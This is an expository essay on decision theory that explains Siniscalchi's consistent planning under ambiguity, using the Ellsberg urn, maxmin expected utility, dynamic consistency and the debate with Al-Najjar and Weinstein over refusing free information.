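# Siniscalchi's consistent planning under ambiguity, and whether dynamic coherence requires expected utility

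## Why ambiguity aversion leads an agent to change its plans

Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown. In decision theory, dynamic choice under ambiguity concerns agents who choose in several steps and learn something between steps, without knowing the probabilities of what they might learn. Many people dislike ambiguity and prefer a bet at known odds to a similar bet at unknown odds. An ambiguity-averse agent can make a plan, receive news it knew it might receive, and then no longer want to carry out the plan. Expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, produces no such reversals, and some theorists conclude that an agent must follow it for its choices to be coherent over time. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, resists that conclusion and uses an example with a single urn to show how ambiguity aversion can conflict with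 keeping to a plan.

### The urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the other 60 are blue or green in proportions the agent doesn't know. Someone will draw one ball.

An act assigns a prize to each possible state of the world. Here the states are the three colours, so an act can be written as three numbers, in the order amber, blue, green. For example, (1, 0, 0) is a bet that pays 1 if the colour is amber and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, suppose the agent values each prize at its amount.

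An expected-utility agent has one probability for each colour. It multiplies each prize by the probability of its colour, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. If it learns that the ball is not green, it applies Bayes' rule by setting the probability of green to zero and scaling up the other two in proportion until they sum to one.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people neither behave this way nor wish to. Offered a bet on amber, (1, 0, 0), or a bet on blue, (0, 1, 0), they choose amber, which has a known chance of 1/3, while blue could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. Offered "amber or green", (1, 0, 1), or "blue or green", (0, 1, 1), they choose "blue or green", which has a known chance of 2/3. No probabilities fit both choices, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) explain for a similar urn in *The Subjective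 Approach to Ambiguity*. The first choice implies that amber is more probable than blue. The second implies that "blue or green" is more probable than "amber or green", and so that blue is more probable than amber.

The best-known rule that fits Ellsberg's choices is maxmin expected utility (MEU), from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility*. An MEU agent holds a set of probability distributions, called priors, calculates an act's expected utility under each, and ranks acts by the lowest result. For the urn, Siniscalchi takes every prior that gives amber probability exactly 1/3, so blue can have any probability from 0 to 2/3 and green has the rest. The bet on amber is worth 1/3 under every prior, so it ranks above the bet on blue, which is worth 0 because the worst prior gives blue probability 0. The bet on "blue or green" is worth 2/3 under every prior, so it ranks above "amber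 or green", which is worth only 1/3, its value when green has probability 0. Both rankings match Ellsberg's choices. If the set contains only one prior, MEU is ordinary expected utility.

An MEU agent also needs a way to update its set of priors. Under prior-by-prior updating, it applies Bayes' rule to each one. Suppose it learns that the ball drawn is not green. Amber is then certain under the prior with no blue balls, and has probability 1/3 under the prior with 60 blue balls. Across the whole set, the probability of amber now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of blue from 0 to 2/3.

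### The reversal

A decision tree describes, in order, all the choices an agent can make and all the information it receives. In Siniscalchi's tree, the agent first chooses between a safe action, s, and a bet, c. With either choice, it gets an amount x if the ball is green. This amount is fixed in advance at either 0 or 1, and the agent knows which. If the ball is amber or blue, an agent that chose s gets 1/2. An agent that chose c learns only that the ball is not green, and then bets 1 on either amber (action a) or blue (action b).

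At the start there are three plans to consider. Working out the lowest expected utility of each gives these values:

| Plan | Act it produces | Value if x = 0 | Value if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, then a | (1, 0, x) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c, then b | (0, 1, x) | 0 | 2/3 |
| s | (1/2, 1/2, x) | 1/6 | 1/2 |

When x = 0, the agent does not change its plan. It likes "c then a" best, and if it hears "not green", it still prefers a to b, since a is then worth 1/3 and b is worth 0.

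With x = 1, the best plan at the start is "c then b", but the values after the news are still 1/3 for a and 0 for b. So the agent takes c intending to bet on blue, hears that the ball is not green, and bets on amber instead. It has then followed "c then a", the plan it ranked last at the start.

The agent changes its plan because of the green prize. When x = 1, an agent who bets on blue wins if the ball is either blue or green, so the chance of winning is 60 in 90 regardless of how many balls are of each colour. Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the green prize can no longer make up for a shortage of blue balls. The agent can then win only if the ball is blue, and the urn may contain no blue balls.

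An expected-utility agent does not have this problem. It prefers "c then a" to "c then b" at the start, whatever x is, exactly when it thinks amber is more probable than blue, and it prefers a to b after "not green" under the same condition. It also never strictly prefers s, because s pays the average of the two bets' payoffs and the better bet is worth at least that average.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the reversal affects any agent that makes Ellsberg's choices and whose later preferences depend only on the event it has observed, not just an MEU agent with a particular updating rule. After "not green", the agent must rank a and b the same way for x = 0 and x = 1, because the green prize is now out of reach. If it prefers a, it reverses its initial ranking of the two bets when x = 1. If it prefers b, it reverses that ranking when x = 0. A different updating rule can move the reversal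 from one tree to the other, but can't remove it as long as later preferences depend on the event alone.

An agent can change its plans even without ambiguity. Siniscalchi builds a second tree, with 100 numbered balls and known probabilities, for an agent that distorts probabilities as people seem to in Maurice Allais's choice experiments. This agent also plans one thing and then prefers another.

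### What the agent violates

Several properties that expected utility delivers together come apart in this tree.

An agent satisfies reduction if it values a plan only by the act the plan produces, regardless of the order of choices and events. The MEU agent satisfies it, so in the table "c then b" with x = 1 is just the act (0, 1, 1). Agents that prefer uncertainty to be resolved early rather than late, for example, violate reduction.

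Consequentialism means that preferences at a decision point depend only on what can still happen, not on past choices or forgone prizes. The MEU agent also satisfies consequentialism, because once it knows the ball is not green, the size of the green prize does not affect its preferences.

The agent lacks dynamic consistency, the property that preferences at different decision points agree, so that the plan that is best at the start stays best later. Siniscalchi's axiom uses later preferences to constrain earlier ones. If one action leads to something at least as good as another whatever the agent learns next, and to something strictly better in at least one case, the agent must strictly prefer that action now. When x = 1, the two bets pay the same after "green", and the agent strictly prefers a after "not green". By the axiom, it should prefer "c then a" at the start, but it prefers "c then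 b".

It also violates the sure-thing principle, which goes back to Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). Savage introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Savage treats this as a loose idea and formalizes it as postulate P2, under which the ranking of two acts does not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. The bets (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) pay the same on green. Raising that common payment from 0 to 1 turns them into (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Under P2 the ranking must stay the same, but in Ellsberg's choices it reverses. The MEU agent is like a businessman who would buy after hearing one result and would not mind buying after hearing the other,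 but refuses to buy before the election.

Suppose an agent in this tree is dynamically consistent, so that it ranks "c then a" and "c then b" at the start the same way it ranks a and b after "not green". Suppose it is also consequentialist, so that the later ranking does not depend on x. Then the ranking at the start cannot depend on x either, which is what P2 requires for this pair of acts. An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices violates P2, so if it keeps reduction, it must give up dynamic consistency or consequentialism.

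Siniscalchi's Proposition 1 makes this exact. It assumes consequentialism, and it assumes that every event the tree can reveal matters to the agent. Two statements are then equivalent:

1. The agent's initial preferences over plans are complete and transitive and satisfy P2 for the events in the tree, and its later preferences come from them by Bayesian updating.
2. Its preferences over plans are complete and transitive at every decision point, and they are dynamically consistent.

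"Bayesian updating" is defined here in terms of preferences, not probabilities. After an event, the agent prefers one plan to another exactly when, at the start, it prefers the first to the second with some common continuation attached to both outside the event. If P2 holds, the choice of continuation doesn't affect the ranking. But under this rule the MEU agent ranks a above b if the continuation pays 0 on green, and b above a if it pays 1.

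Siniscalchi calls the result a folk theorem because versions of it go back to Savage. The result concerns only the events in the tree, so an agent can violate P2 for events it will never learn about separately and still be dynamically consistent in that tree. P2 is also only one of the postulates from which Savage derives expected utility, so dynamic consistency in a given tree does not by itself make an agent an expected-utility maximizer.

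Prior-by-prior updating still preserves a limited form of dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi adapts an axiom from earlier work that covers only comparisons between a plan and a fixed prize. If the agent finds the rest of the plan at least as good as the prize after the news, and the plan pays at least as much as the prize in every state the news rules out, then the agent must also find the plan at least as good as the prize before the news. If the agent's initial preferences are MEU, prior-by-prior updating is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and its mirror images. The axiom doesn't apply to the urn example because the agent there compares two uncertain plans.

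### The case for expected utility

One can take this as a reason to tolerate dynamic inconsistency, but Savage and the economist Peter Hammond give reasons to take it as evidence that Ellsberg's choices are a mistake.

Savage considers a person who must choose between two acts, f and g, after finding out whether some event B has happened. Choosing later amounts to choosing now among four acts: f in either case, g in either case, f if B and g if not, or g if B and f if not. If the person's preferences satisfy P2, the best of the four prescribes for B what the person would prefer given B, so deciding in advance leads to the same choice as waiting. For Savage, a phrase like "preferred, if B were known" has a definite meaning only because of P2.

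Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, starts from behaviour in decision trees and derives preferences from it. Hammond objects that under rival theories people revise their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the meantime". The argument uses three axioms. First, a theory of choice must give an answer in every finite decision tree. Second, it must prescribe the same thing at a decision point whether one looks at the whole tree or only at the part that remains. Third, if two trees offer the same set of possible results, the prescribed behaviour must lead to the same results in both. Hammond calls this third axiom "consequentialism", but it is much stronger than the property of that name in Siniscalchi's paper, because it makes the shape of the tree irrelevant.

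The MEU agent violates Hammond's axioms in the urn example with x = 1. If it chooses at once between (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), it takes (0, 1, 1). If it waits for the news and then chooses between a and b, it ends up with (1, 0, 1), even though the same two acts were available both times. For an agent that satisfies the axioms, the choice after "not green" is the same whatever green pays, and it must match the choice the agent would make at once. The choice made at once therefore cannot depend on the green prize either, which is again the sure-thing principle.

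The 1992 paper works with known probabilities, and its axioms yield a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their order unchanged. Adding continuity gives expected utility. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, extends the result to events without given probabilities. A consequence is regrettable in this sense if it results from a mistake the agent could have foreseen, rather than from bad luck. An agent's preferences allow it to avoid such consequences in every finite decision tree if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. Hammond states that these conditions exclude the multiple-prior preferences that Ellsberg's work inspired.

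I think how much any theorem like this proves depends on its most demanding axiom, which here is that the shape of the decision tree is irrelevant.

Hammond requires that prescriptions stay the same in the remaining part of a tree, a demand he calls almost tautological. The MEU agent meets it, because after "not green" it bets on amber in any tree. It breaks only the last of the three axioms. A defender of the agent can answer that choosing at once lets the agent bind itself, which it cannot do if it waits, and that a list of available acts omits this difference. Hammond answers such objections by writing whatever matters into the description of the consequences, though he admits that this risks making the axiom a tautology.

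A more damaging argument needs no axiom beyond a preference for more over less. It concerns a naive agent, which picks the plan that looks best now without foreseeing that it will depart from it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe the argument, and it applies easily to Siniscalchi's urn. The agent can either take the act (1, 0, 1) for free or pay 0.1 for the bet c with x = 1, which gives it 1 if the ball is green and otherwise lets it choose between a and b after hearing "not green". The agent values the free act at 1/3 and the plan "c then b" at 2/3, or about 0.57 after the fee, so it pays the fee. It receives 1 if the ball is green, but otherwise it switches to a. It has therefore paid 0.1 for exactly the act it could have had for free, and it is 0.1 worse off in every state, with 0.9 instead of 1 or a loss of 0.1 instead of 0. The same would happen with any fee below 1/3.

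In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi concedes that naive choice fails a minimal test of rationality: preferences must be transitive and must not lead to strictly dominated choices, which pay less than some alternative in every state. But the agent takes the loss only if its preference changes and it fails to foresee the change. If it knew it would switch to *a*, it would see that the fee buys nothing and would keep its 0.1. Siniscalchi's proposed answer, consistent planning, relies on that foresight, though Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that consistent planning can make an agent avoid free information.

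## Siniscalchi's answer: axioms on preferences over decision trees

Consistent planning was first proposed for a problem without uncertainty. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives extra weight to the near term. Such a person plans to start saving next month, but when next month comes, puts it off again. Strotz showed that people whose discounting depends on how far away a date is will always keep to their original plans only if they discount at a constant rate. Anyone else who notices the problem can try to remove the later options in advance, as Strotz did by taking a nine-month salary in twelve instalments and giving up the interest. Where that is impossible, the person can discard every plan that they would later abandon and choose "the best plan among those that he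 will actually follow".

To use this rule, an agent needs correct beliefs about its own later choices. An observer cannot see those beliefs or infer them from how the agent ranks acts. Economists have usually dealt with this by treating the person at each date as a separate player and consistent planning as the solution of the game between them. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared them to a family of brothers. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the income of an estate, and then he dies and the next oldest takes over.

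Siniscalchi objects that this reading gives up the individual as the unit of agency and gives no account of what it would mean for one person to adopt consistent planning. It also leaves unclear whose welfare counts when the selves disagree. Strotz had accepted that consequence and thought that weighing one self against another raises the same difficulties as comparing the welfare of different people.

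### One preference over whole trees

Siniscalchi starts instead from a single ranking of whole decision trees, which the agent holds before anything happens. The idea comes from work that the economist David Kreps began in 1979, in which a person's ranking of menus reveals what they expect to choose from them. A plan is a tree with one action at every decision point, so a ranking of trees includes a ranking of plans. It also covers trees that leave some choices open, which provides information that a ranking of plans alone does not.

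In the urn example with x = 1, a sophisticated agent values the trees at the start as follows:

| Tree | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| c, with only b available later | 2/3 |
| s | 1/2 |
| The full tree: s, or c with a and b both available later | 1/2 |
| c, with a and b both available later | 1/3 |
| c, with only a available later | 1/3 |

MEU fixes the values of the three plans, but not of the two trees that leave a choice open. The agent is indifferent between having both bets available after c and having only a. It would strictly prefer to have only b, so it does not dislike b. It must therefore expect to choose a whenever a is available. A naive agent ranks the three plans the same way, but it expects to bet on blue, so it assigns a value of 2/3 to c with both bets available.

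An observer who already knows that the agent will prefer a after "not green" can infer from these rankings that the agent is sophisticated. An observer who instead assumes sophistication can infer from the same rankings that the agent will prefer a.

### The algorithm

Consistent planning works backward from the last decision points. At each point, the agent considers only the plans it would actually carry out, which are those whose later steps have already survived the procedure. It keeps the plans ranked highest by the preference it will hold at that point, then moves one step earlier and repeats the process until it reaches the start.

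In the tree with x = 1, the agent makes its last decision after choosing c and learning "not green". At that point a is worth 1/3 and b is worth 0, so the agent chooses a. At the start, it compares "c then a", worth 1/3, with s, worth 1/2, and chooses s. The plan "c then b" would be worth 2/3, but the agent has already eliminated it. With x = 0, the agent again expects to choose a later, but s is now worth 1/6, so it chooses c.

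If two actions tie at a later point, the agent uses the preference it held one step earlier to break the tie, a rule that ordinary backward induction does not have.

### The axioms behind the algorithm

Siniscalchi derives this procedure from three axioms about how the agent ranks trees.

Axiom 10, Sophistication, concerns actions that the agent will strictly reject later. Suppose that at some later decision point the agent will strictly prefer every action in a set G to every other action available there. Then removing those other actions does not change the value of the tree now:

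tree ~ the same tree with only G available at that point

The symbol ~ means indifference. In the urn example, the agent strictly prefers a to b after learning "not green", so at the start the agent is indifferent between keeping b and removing it.

Axiom 12, Strategic rationality, applies to the choice the agent faces now. Adding actions to a menu does not change its value if the agent currently likes them no better than those already on it. The axiom excludes people who find an inferior option tempting and would pay to remove it, and people who value flexibility for its own sake. Any unusual behaviour that remains must come from changes in information and in the ambiguity the agent perceives.

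These two axioms are enough to solve the urn tree with x = 1. Sophistication lets the agent remove b, which leaves a choice between "c then a" and s. Strategic rationality then lets it remove "c then a", because s is better. The full tree is therefore worth as much as s.

Axiom 11, Weak commitment, deals with ties. If the agent will be indifferent among all the actions it could face at the next step, it values the tree as though it could commit to one of them now. Siniscalchi notes that this is an optimistic assumption about one's ability to carry out earlier wishes, whereas people often read MEU as a pessimistic rule. But the agent cannot commit now to an action if it will strictly prefer a different one later.

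Theorem 2 connects the axioms to the algorithm. Suppose that the agent's ranking of plans is complete and transitive at every decision point. Then two statements are equivalent:

1. The agent's ranking of all trees is also complete and transitive at every decision point, and Axioms 10, 11 and 12 hold.
2. At every decision point, the agent is indifferent between any tree and each of that tree's consistent-planning solutions.

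To derive the second statement from the first, Siniscalchi simplifies a tree backward from its end. Once only tied actions remain at the later points, Weak commitment lets the agent treat the choice among them as part of the decision one step earlier. Sophistication then removes whatever the agent would strictly reject at that step. At the start of the tree, Strategic rationality removes the remaining inferior plans. None of these changes affects the tree's value, so the full tree has the same value as the solution.

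The axioms nearly state the consistent planning algorithm one step at a time, so the theorem gives little independent reason to think that consistent planning is rational. The theorem is useful because it gives consistent planning a meaning for a single agent and shows which choices between trees would refute it.

The theorem also does not restrict how the agent ranks acts, except that its ranking of plans must be complete and transitive. The agent can make Ellsberg's choices, violate the sure-thing principle and reduction, and update its beliefs by any rule. In the abstract of a 2006 version, Siniscalchi calls ambiguity attitudes, updating rules and sophisticated choice "mutually orthogonal", meaning each can vary independently of the others.

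### Recovering later preferences from earlier ones

Theorem 2 takes the agent's later preferences as given. In the urn example, the initial ranking of trees revealed that the agent would later prefer a to b, but only because the agent strictly preferred "c then b" to "c then a" at the start. If it had been indifferent between those plans, the comparison would not have revealed its later preference.

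Siniscalchi therefore uses sure prizes to measure how the agent will value each bet after the news. Suppose that x = 1 and that after "not green" the agent can choose between b and a sure amount y. The agent will then value b at 0, so it will take any positive y. Foreseeing this, it values the tree at only 0.1 when y = 0.1, although the same tree without the sure amount is worth 2/3. If the choice is instead between a and y, the agent will keep a as long as y is below 1/3. The cut-offs, 0 for b and 1/3 for a, equal the agent's later values for the two bets, and an observer can find both from its initial ranking of trees.

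Theorem 1 states when this method works. It assumes that the initial ranking of trees is complete and transitive and that every event the agent might observe matters to it. One set of axioms concerns the agent's actual later preferences:

- **Axiom 3 (Stable tastes):** news does not change how the agent ranks prizes.
- **Axiom 4 (Conditional dominance):** if all the prizes in a tree lie between two amounts, so does the agent's valuation of the tree.
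- **Axiom 5 (Conditional prize-tree continuity):** preferences do not jump as a sure prize varies.
- **Axiom 6 (Weak sophistication):** the agent correctly foresees its choices between a tree and a sure prize.

Axioms 7, 8 and 9 concern only the initial ranking. Axiom 7 is another continuity condition. Under Axiom 8, the agent expects to reject a sure prize if everything in the alternative tree is better, and to take the prize if everything in that tree is worse. Under Axiom 9, Separability, the choice the agent expects to make after an event does not depend on what it would have received if the event had not happened.

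By Theorem 1, the later preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy Axioms 3 to 6 if and only if the initial ranking satisfies Axioms 7 to 9 and the later preferences match those that the cut-offs reveal.

Separability resembles the sure-thing principle, but it requires only that the agent's prediction about its later choice stay the same when the green prize changes. The sure-thing principle would require the agent's initial ranking of "c then a" and "c then b" to stay the same. An ambiguity-averse agent can satisfy Separability and still make Ellsberg's choices.

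A naive agent in the urn example violates it. Suppose that after learning "not green", this agent will choose between b, the bet on blue, and a sure 0.1. It expects to follow whichever plan looks better at the start, which is to take the sure amount if green pays 0 and to bet on blue if green pays 1. Its prediction therefore depends on the prize for green, which it can no longer win when it chooses.

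Theorem 3 combines these results into a statement about the initial ranking alone. If this ranking satisfies Axioms 7 to 9 and the cut-offs define the agent's later preferences, then Axioms 10 to 12 hold exactly when the agent initially values every tree the same as its consistent-planning solution.

Theorem 4 applies the approach to MEU and assumes reduction. It adds Axiom 13, the limited form of dynamic consistency for comparisons with a fixed prize, which singles out prior-by-prior updating. Axioms 10 to 13 hold exactly when the agent runs the algorithm using the lowest expected utility under its updated priors at each point. The theorem requires every prior to give every observable event a positive probability. The urn as described fails this condition because under one prior there are no green balls. Giving blue and green a tiny minimum probability fixes this without changing any of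 the agent's choices.

### Why ties need their own axiom

Siniscalchi changes the priors in the urn example to show why the axioms can't be simplified by extending Sophistication to ties and dropping Weak commitment. Amber's probability now lies between 1/90 and 30/90, and blue's lies between 2/90 and 15/90.

After "not green", the worst case for a is one amber ball for every 15 blue ones, so a is worth 1/16. The worst case for b is two blue balls for every 30 amber ones, so b is also worth 1/16. At the start, with x = 1, "c then a" is worth more than "c then b". "c then a" loses only if the ball is blue, so it is worth 75/90, while "c then b" loses only if the ball is amber, so it is worth 60/90.

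The safe action s is worth 67.5/90, so the agent's first choice depends on how it will break the later tie. It should take c if it expects to choose a, and s if it expects to choose b. Consistent planning breaks the tie in favour of a, so the agent takes c.

Axiom 14, Strong sophistication, would let the agent remove actions that are merely no better than those it keeps. Since a and b are tied after "not green", the agent could remove either without changing the value of the tree. "c then a" and "c then b" would then have to be equally good at the start, which contradicts their values of 75/90 and 60/90.

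This problem also arises without specially chosen priors, because an uncertain bet is normally worth the same as some sure amount. With the original priors, the agent is indifferent between b and a sure 0 after "not green". Strong sophistication would then require it to be indifferent at the start between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), but it values the first act at 2/3 and the second at 0.

Proposition 2 gives the general result. It assumes that preferences are complete and transitive at every decision point, that every plan has an equivalent sure prize, that tastes are stable, and that improving the prize after any observable event makes a plan strictly better. If Strong sophistication also holds, the initial preferences must satisfy the sure-thing principle for the events in the tree, later preferences must follow from Bayesian updating, and the agent must be dynamically consistent. Under Strong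 sophistication, later indifference implies indifference at the start, so the agent can replace the rest of a plan with its sure equivalent and value the plan step by step, as an expected-utility agent does.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, had already derived a version of consistent planning from preferences over decision problems, but without uncertainty. Under their main axiom, No Compromise, a combination of two menus is exactly as good as one of the two. A person can then prefer a smaller menu, but only if they expect to choose from the part they would like to remove.

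This axiom concerns only what the person prefers at the start, and a naive person can satisfy it. Gul and Pesendorfer also use the person's later choices to test whether expectations are correct. They require that a menu be worth as much as any option the person is willing to choose from it. If two options tie, the person is willing to choose either, so both must have been equally good earlier. This requirement corresponds to Strong sophistication. In their setting, with finitely many consumption levels and no uncertainty, it still allows tastes to change. Under ambiguity, where bets tie with sure prizes, it excludes the preferences that Siniscalchi wants to study.

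In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, several systems of later preferences can fit the same initial ranking, whereas the cut-offs in Siniscalchi's model identify only one.

### Whose welfare counts

Siniscalchi uses the single initial preference to answer the welfare question that the many-selves reading leaves open. A policy that removes option a from the urn tree with x = 1 would let the agent carry out "c then b", which raises the value of the tree at the start from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent would pay up to 1/6 for the policy, even though it knows that after "not green" it will wish a were still available. Siniscalchi concludes that the policy is good for the agent if we identify welfare with choice, as economists usually do, and someone must make an irreversible decision at the start.

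This argument depends largely on the condition about timing. The theorems show that one preference can account for the agent's behaviour, but they do not show that a preference held before the news should override one held after it. After learning "not green", the agent knows more than it did at the start and strictly prefers to have a.

Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the conflict in a savings example by treating high early consumption as a temptation that the person cannot resist. On this interpretation, the person has the same ranking at every date and is always better off when the temptation is unavailable. This interpretation fits someone who overspends, but an agent that bets on amber because its information has changed is not obviously giving in to temptation.

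### Limits of the framework

The main theorems assume that information arrives in a fixed sequence within each tree, whatever the agent does. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, criticize other models of choice under ambiguity for the same assumption, because it severely limits the problems those models can represent naturally. Siniscalchi suggests solving trees with different information separately and then comparing their solutions. An earlier version of the paper allows actions to affect information.

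The trees are also finite. This avoids the difficulty, discussed by Gul and Pesendorfer, that consistent planning may not be well defined when a person has infinitely many options. The earlier version of Siniscalchi's paper covers some infinite trees.

If the ball is green, the agent never reaches the choice between a and b, so nobody can observe which it would have preferred. Theorem 1 therefore needs either an assumption that the agent's actual later preferences match the ones it expects to have, or axioms that imply this. Expected utility has the same problem, because Bayesian updating gives the agent's actual later preferences only if the agent is dynamically consistent.

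Theorem 3 does not require the assumption because it concerns only the agent's initial ranking and the expectations that ranking reveals. But those expectations can be wrong. An agent that always expects to bet on blue after "not green", whatever green would have paid, could satisfy every axiom in Theorem 3 and still bet on amber when it makes the choice.

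## The dispute over refusing free information, and the rival remedies

A consistent planner avoids the naive agent's sure loss but may refuse free information. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, the published version of their critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) count this refusal among the behaviours that most economists would call absurd or irrational.

Their example uses Ellsberg's urn, where a green ball pays 1. The agent can bet on amber or blue at once, or first learn whether the ball is green. Betting on blue at once is worth 2/3, but waiting is worth only 1/3 because the agent will switch to amber after learning "not green". A sophisticated agent foresees this switch, so it chooses not to learn and would pay up to 1/3 to avoid the news.

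### Would the choice survive reflection?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein take their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. By this test, a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after hearing an analysis of it that contains no new information. Many people, for example, judge an event less likely than one of the cases it includes, but see the mistake once someone explains it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose to ignore free data would be embarrassed in the same way. They find the refusal especially odd under ambiguity, because theorists introduced ambiguity to describe a lack of reliable information, and that lack should make information more valuable.

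Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject two comparisons that could be used to defend the agent. The first is with a smoker who throws away cigarettes to avoid temptation. They argue that the smoker cannot reason away a craving, which has a physical cause, but the agent made its decision model to help it think and can change the model if it leads the agent to avoid evidence. The second comparison is with games, where a player may gain by limiting its own options because this changes what an opponent does, but the agent with the urn has no opponent.

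In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts the reflection test but applies it earlier. Theorists should first let people reconsider their preferences for as long as they like, then study the preferences that remain. If someone still prefers blue now and amber after "not green", critics cannot fault how that person handles the conflict just because the two preferences conflict. Critics who insist on dynamic consistency at that point are expressing their own taste. Siniscalchi answers the point about cravings in the same way, arguing that anyone who disliked their model's recommendations would already have rejected the model.

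This reply assumes that ambiguity aversion passes the reflection test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict instead that people able to plan this far ahead will give up their ambiguity aversion when they notice the reversal. This is an empirical question, and Siniscalchi ends the reply by suggesting that experiments may be a better guide than abstract argument.

### Information against commitment

Siniscalchi's other argument, which does not depend on how people would reflect, is that betting at once differs from waiting in two ways. The agent has less information, and it chooses with the preferences it holds now. Refusing to wait therefore does not show a dislike of information, just as preferring an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 2 does not show a liking for risk, since the gamble also pays more on average.

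To isolate the agent's attitude to information, we would have to let it commit to a plan in both cases. It would then be indifferent between betting on blue now and betting on blue after the news, since both produce (0, 1, 1). More generally, free information cannot hurt an agent that can commit to any plan, because it can commit to ignoring the information.

Siniscalchi also points out that the news in this example would be useless even to an agent that could commit, because it makes no new act available. In a modified version, an immediate bet on blue wins only if the ball is blue, while a bet on amber still wins on amber or green. Without the news, the agent's best option is worth 1/3. With the news, an agent that could commit would plan to bet on blue after "not green" and collect the prize after "green". That plan is worth 2/3, so the news adds 1/3. An agent that can't commit will bet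 on amber after "not green", which brings the value back to 1/3, so the news adds nothing.

In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit the founders of the ambiguity literature with exposing real weaknesses in economics. They agree that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them, but they object to treating the response to this gap as a matter of taste. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should seek robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. Such choices depend on context and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

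### A signal the agent bets against

In the 2011 paper, Siniscalchi gives an example in which information keeps some of its value even when the agent can't commit to a plan. Suppose an unknown fact is either X or Y, and the agent wins 100 if it bets on the right one and nothing otherwise. Before betting, it can see a signal that also reads X or Y.

The set of priors consists of two extreme priors and all mixtures of them. With an error rate of 0.1, both extremes give probability 0.1 to each of the two ways the signal can be wrong. The first extreme gives the remaining 0.8 to the signal and the fact both being X, and the second gives it to both being Y.

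| Plan | Chance of winning, first prior | Chance of winning, second prior | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Bet against the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Ignore it and bet on X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ignore it and bet on Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 |

(The paper's text misprints the states in which the first plan wins. They are the ones where the signal matches the fact.)

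An agent that can commit will follow the signal. Following it is worth 80 and betting without it is worth 10, so the signal is worth 80 − 10 = 70. An agent that can't commit has to predict how it will bet after seeing the signal. If it sees X, the fact is X with probability 8/9 under the first prior and 0 under the second. In the worst case, a bet on X wins with probability 0 and a bet on Y wins with probability 1/9, so the agent bets on Y. After seeing Y, it bets on X for the same reason. Always betting against the signal is worth 20, so the signal is worth only 20 − 10 = 10.

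Siniscalchi uses the example to show that a lack of commitment can reduce the value of information without eliminating it. But the example is a bigger problem for consistent planning than the paper suggests. Under every prior in the set, following the signal wins with probability 0.8 and betting against it wins with probability 0.2. The agent ends up with a plan that is worse than another under every prior it considers possible, whereas in the urn example, switching to amber is the better choice under priors with fewer than 30 blue balls.

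The agent does this because, after either reading of the signal, it worries most about the prior under which that reading is always wrong. Under one extreme prior, a signal of X is usually right and a signal of Y is always wrong, and the other extreme prior reverses this. No single prior makes both readings always wrong. The agent's plan still passes Siniscalchi's minimal test of rationality, since it wins whenever the signal is wrong and so is not statewise dominated. Anyone who thinks rationality rules out a plan that is worse under all of the agent's priors will want a stricter test.

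The signal's positive value also depends on the agent being unable to randomize, which Siniscalchi's framework allows only if the tree explicitly includes it. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin and then bet. Without the signal, it can bet on X after heads and Y after tails, which wins with probability 0.5 under every prior. It will carry out this plan, because the two bets remain tied after the toss and consistent planning breaks ties by the earlier preference. With the signal, it will still bet against whatever it sees, however the coin lands. The signal now lowers the value of its position from 50 to 20, so it would pay up to 30 not to see it.

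### Fitting the priors to the news

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by restricting the agent's set of priors. Their 2003 model, recursive multiple priors, requires the set to be "rectangular" for the news the agent will receive. This means that combining one prior's probabilities for the news with another prior's probabilities conditional on the news must give a prior that is also in the set.

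Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the urn fails this condition when the news is whether the ball is green. The prior with no blue balls gives "not green" a probability of 1/3. The prior with 60 blue balls gives amber a probability of 1/3 after "not green". Combining them gives amber an overall probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but every prior in the set gives it 1/3.

The agent can make its set rectangular by adding all such combinations. The probability of amber then ranges from 1/9 to 1, so the value of the bet on "blue or green" falls from 2/3 to 0, while "amber or green" is still worth 1/3. The agent now prefers "amber or green" from the start and never changes its mind, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. It must also treat the probability of amber as unknown, even though it knows that 30 of the 90 balls are amber.

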